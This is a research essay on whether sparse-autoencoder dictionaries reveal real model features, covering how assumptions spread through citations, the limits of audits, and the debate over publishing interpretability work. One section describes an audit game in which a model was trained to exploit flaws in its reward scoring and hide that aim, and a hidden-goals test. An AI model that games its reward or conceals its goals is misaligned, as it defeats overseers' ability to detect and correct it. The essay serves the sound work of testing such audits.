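An engineer compressing a picture can judge a dictionary by how short and accurate its descriptions are. Two quite different dictionaries might work equally well, and neither has to be the true one. When interpretability researchers began using dictionaries to find out what a network represents, they needed a stronger assumption, that the learned directions correspond to units the network itself uses. They borrowed the mathematics from signal processing, but its success there was not evidence for this assumption.

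### How a hypothesis becomes a premise

Papers on data selection show how an assumption can pass from one paper to another through a citation. Jing and colleagues cite *Toy Models of Superposition* for the claim that raw activations superimpose many concepts on the same dimensions, but that paper left open whether its results for toy networks also hold for real ones. Jing and colleagues also call their clusters of problems "functional regions" of the model and compare them to brain regions. Their accuracy scores can show that the clusters are useful for training, but not that the model is organized this way.

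Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that sparsity "guarantees the features are highly independent and accurate". The "lion" example and Korznikov and colleagues' tests on synthetic data both showed that sparsity guarantees neither independence nor accuracy.

Swift and Psounis's central premise is that examples expressing a dataset's most prominent latents are the most useful for training. They call this a hypothesis and test it by measuring performance. They are less cautious when they introduce autoencoders, where they describe latents as mapped to individual concepts.

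These papers show that assumptions can lose their qualifications when researchers cite them for a new purpose. They don't show that moving from safety to capabilities work causes this, since qualifications also disappear within interpretability, as they did between the *Gemma Scope 2* paper and Google's model card. Three papers are also too few to show how common the problem is.

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of interpretability's influence, built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two major conferences on natural language processing, covering 2018 to 2023, and surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners. It did not measure whether assumptions pass between safety and capabilities work. Most citations to work on interpretability and analysis came from papers on other topics. Influential interpretability papers were cited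 most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results.

Untested assumptions could pass between papers most easily through background citations, because researchers can cite work as background without using it in an experiment. But citation counts don't show whether the citing sentence was "networks may store features in superposition" or "networks store features in superposition".

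The survey provides slightly more direct evidence. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 65% said it had changed their mental models of what language models can and can't do, and 60% said it had given them research ideas. Mosbach and colleagues also found that many influential papers introduced new metaphors, including the "residual stream". These results suggest that ways of thinking spread, but the changed mental models may be more or less accurate than the old ones. The study compares interpretability with the rest of language research, a division that doesn't match the one between safety and capabilities. It also leaves out blog posts and the main machine-learning conferences, where much of the work on sparse autoencoders appears.

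Researchers could measure the spread of an assumption directly by recording whether each paper that cites *Toy Models of Superposition* treats superposition as a hypothesis, a fact or something to test. They could then compare safety papers with capabilities papers from the same year. Lee and colleagues' survey of the linear representation hypothesis came close to this, but it did not separate safety papers from capabilities papers.

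### Cooperation without agreement

Historians and sociologists have studied how groups work together without sharing a theory. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison described physics as several communities, including theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, that meet in *trading zones*. He took the idea from anthropology. Two peoples can agree on how to exchange goods while disagreeing about what the goods mean, and they often develop a simplified language for trading. Galison thought physicists and engineers did much the same when they worked together on radar during the Second World War.

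Interpretability has the beginnings of such a language. People with different aims can discuss a latent's number, its layer and how strongly to steer it without agreeing on what it represents. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because Galison's groups worked together closely and adjusted to one another, whereas someone who downloads an autoencoder may never speak to its makers. The groups in interpretability are also less distinct. The Qwen team both builds autoencoders and uses them to improve its own models, so an assumption can pass from one kind of work to the other within the same team.

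Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's 1989 idea of *boundary objects* fits better. A boundary object is flexible enough for different groups to use in their own ways but stable enough for all of them to recognize as the same thing. Star and Griesemer studied a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century, where professional scientists depended on amateur collectors and trappers. A specimen there might be evidence about evolution for the museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, and a source of income for the trapper who caught it.

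Everyone who uses a released autoencoder gets the same weights and latent identifiers, but an auditor can treat latent 6159 as a sign of what a model represents, while an engineer uses it to sort training examples. They can exchange code and results without agreeing on how to interpret the latent.

The museum also shows how cooperation can spread an assumption. Grinnell gave collectors standard instructions for recording details such as where and when they had caught an animal. A trapper could follow them without knowing about Grinnell's theory of how environments shape species. But Grinnell had used the theory to decide which details to record, so it shaped the collection even where the collectors didn't believe it. A sparsity penalty likewise shapes a dictionary whatever its users believe about features.

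The comparison has a limit. A zoologist who doubted a label could go back to the specimen, but someone who has only a list of active latents needs the original activations to recover what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

### Who pays for a false assumption

A false assumption may do more damage in safety work, because researchers are less likely to notice its effects. If an engineer uses a bad dictionary to choose training data, the model should do worse than one trained on data chosen another way, and the engineer can switch methods. Orgad and colleagues point out that ordinary machine learning gets immediate feedback from benchmarks, while interpretability lacks clear signals of success. They say that credibly showing a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a "largely unsolved" problem, even for models with public weights.

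Suppose 10% of models of some type are deceptive, and the auditor's latent never activates on an honest model. She believes it detects 99% of deceptive models, but it detects only 60%. If the latent stays at zero, she calculates a 0.1% chance that the model is deceptive, when the true chance is about 4%. She would see the same zero if the detection rate were 99%, so nothing in the audit reveals her mistake.

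This argument is right about claims of absence, but it overstates how well benchmarks protect capabilities work from false assumptions. Benchmarks can reveal that a tool is useless, but a useful tool can pass them even if the theory about it is false. If length explains much of the benefit of Yang and colleagues' method, the method still works, and their statement about independent features stays in a successful paper. A safety researcher might then cite that success as evidence that the latents are meaningful. This mistake wouldn't hurt the engineer's results, but it could seriously mislead an auditor who relies on it.

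Capabilities researchers also make claims that a benchmark can't check. Suppose a developer used the Qwen team's method of comparing benchmarks and dropped one because all its latents also appeared in another. If the dictionary had missed a skill that only the dropped benchmark tested, the remaining scores might not show the loss. Some safety work, by contrast, gets regular feedback, such as when a team measures a monitor's error rates on labeled attacks. So the risk depends more on whether researchers are claiming that something is absent than on which field they work in.

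Safety researchers can create some of the missing feedback by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behavior and searches of its training data. The fourth team failed to find it and could only query the model.

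This is much better evidence than a readability score, because the experimenters knew the right answer and the tools could have failed. The autoencoders' contribution is less clear, since the successful teams also had access to the training data. Real auditors may not have such informative data, and they can't know that there is anything to find.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' test of hidden goals adds a control, a model that truthfully denies having the goal. Without honest models in the test, an auditor who always reported a hidden goal would get a perfect score.

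Planted behaviors can't fully replace the missing benchmark. If an audit found all 20 planted behaviors, the result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a method that misses 14% of such behaviors. That estimate also applies only to behaviors like the planted ones. Training a model on a narrow set of examples may give it an unusually distinct direction for the new behavior, which would be easier to find than a tendency that developed gradually. To test this, researchers could plant the same behavior in several ways, including some designed to produce a curved or scattered representation, and compare how often the tools find it.

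### The dispute over publishing

The move from induction heads to H3 became a case study in a separate dispute, about whether safety researchers should publish findings that could help others build more powerful models. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) supported interpretability research but argued that people should keep it private once it could significantly advance capabilities. He thought the field was not yet close to that point and that secrecy would slow its growth. He favored a network of researchers from several organizations who would share their results within it and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

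Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan gave evidence that interpretability research had influenced capabilities work. Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, quote Hobbhahn and Chan's observation that two recent capabilities papers cited the work on induction heads as a core motivation, and that the researchers who wrote those papers had confirmed this. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how to share interpretability work, and sharing the riskiest work only with selected people at first.

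Shovelain and Mckernon offer another example, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. This example is weaker because the researchers compared the performance of many trained models and did not need to examine their internals.

People who see H3 as a warning argue that capabilities researchers will get more out of any new insight, because improving a model is easier than making it safe and more people are working on it. But if there are already many ways to improve models, one more may add little, whereas a single workable method could matter a great deal for safety, the harder problem. H3 doesn't show which effect is larger, because we know the finding was useful but not how much longer the design would have taken without it. Fu and colleagues cite a different source for associative recall, so that part of their test was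 available without the finding.

Commenters on Soares's post disagreed about the downsides of secrecy. One argued that interpretability tools, like cars and software libraries, improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. They would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. Another had doubted that interpretability would do much for capabilities, since most progress had come from scale and trial and error, but worried that this could change as larger models made trial and error more expensive.

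Orgad and colleagues count both safety and performance gains as success, provided the method beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. They acknowledge that some researchers consider safety the only goal that should count and treat performance gains as a dual-use problem. They also suggest that practical success is evidence that an insight reflects the model's real behavior. The data-selection studies show why this evidence can be weak, although Orgad and colleagues separately ask researchers to use interventions to check that they have identified the right components.

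This dispute is about the spread of capability, which can happen without assumptions spreading too. H3 helped state space models, but its designers didn't need to believe anything about features or superposition. Conversely, Yang and colleagues' claim about sparsity could mislead an auditor even if their method never improved another model.

A closed group might keep a useful finding away from capabilities researchers, but its members could go on sharing a false assumption, and fewer outsiders could challenge it. Heap and colleagues could compare trained and untrained networks, and Korznikov and colleagues could try random dictionaries, because the methods and the language models were public.
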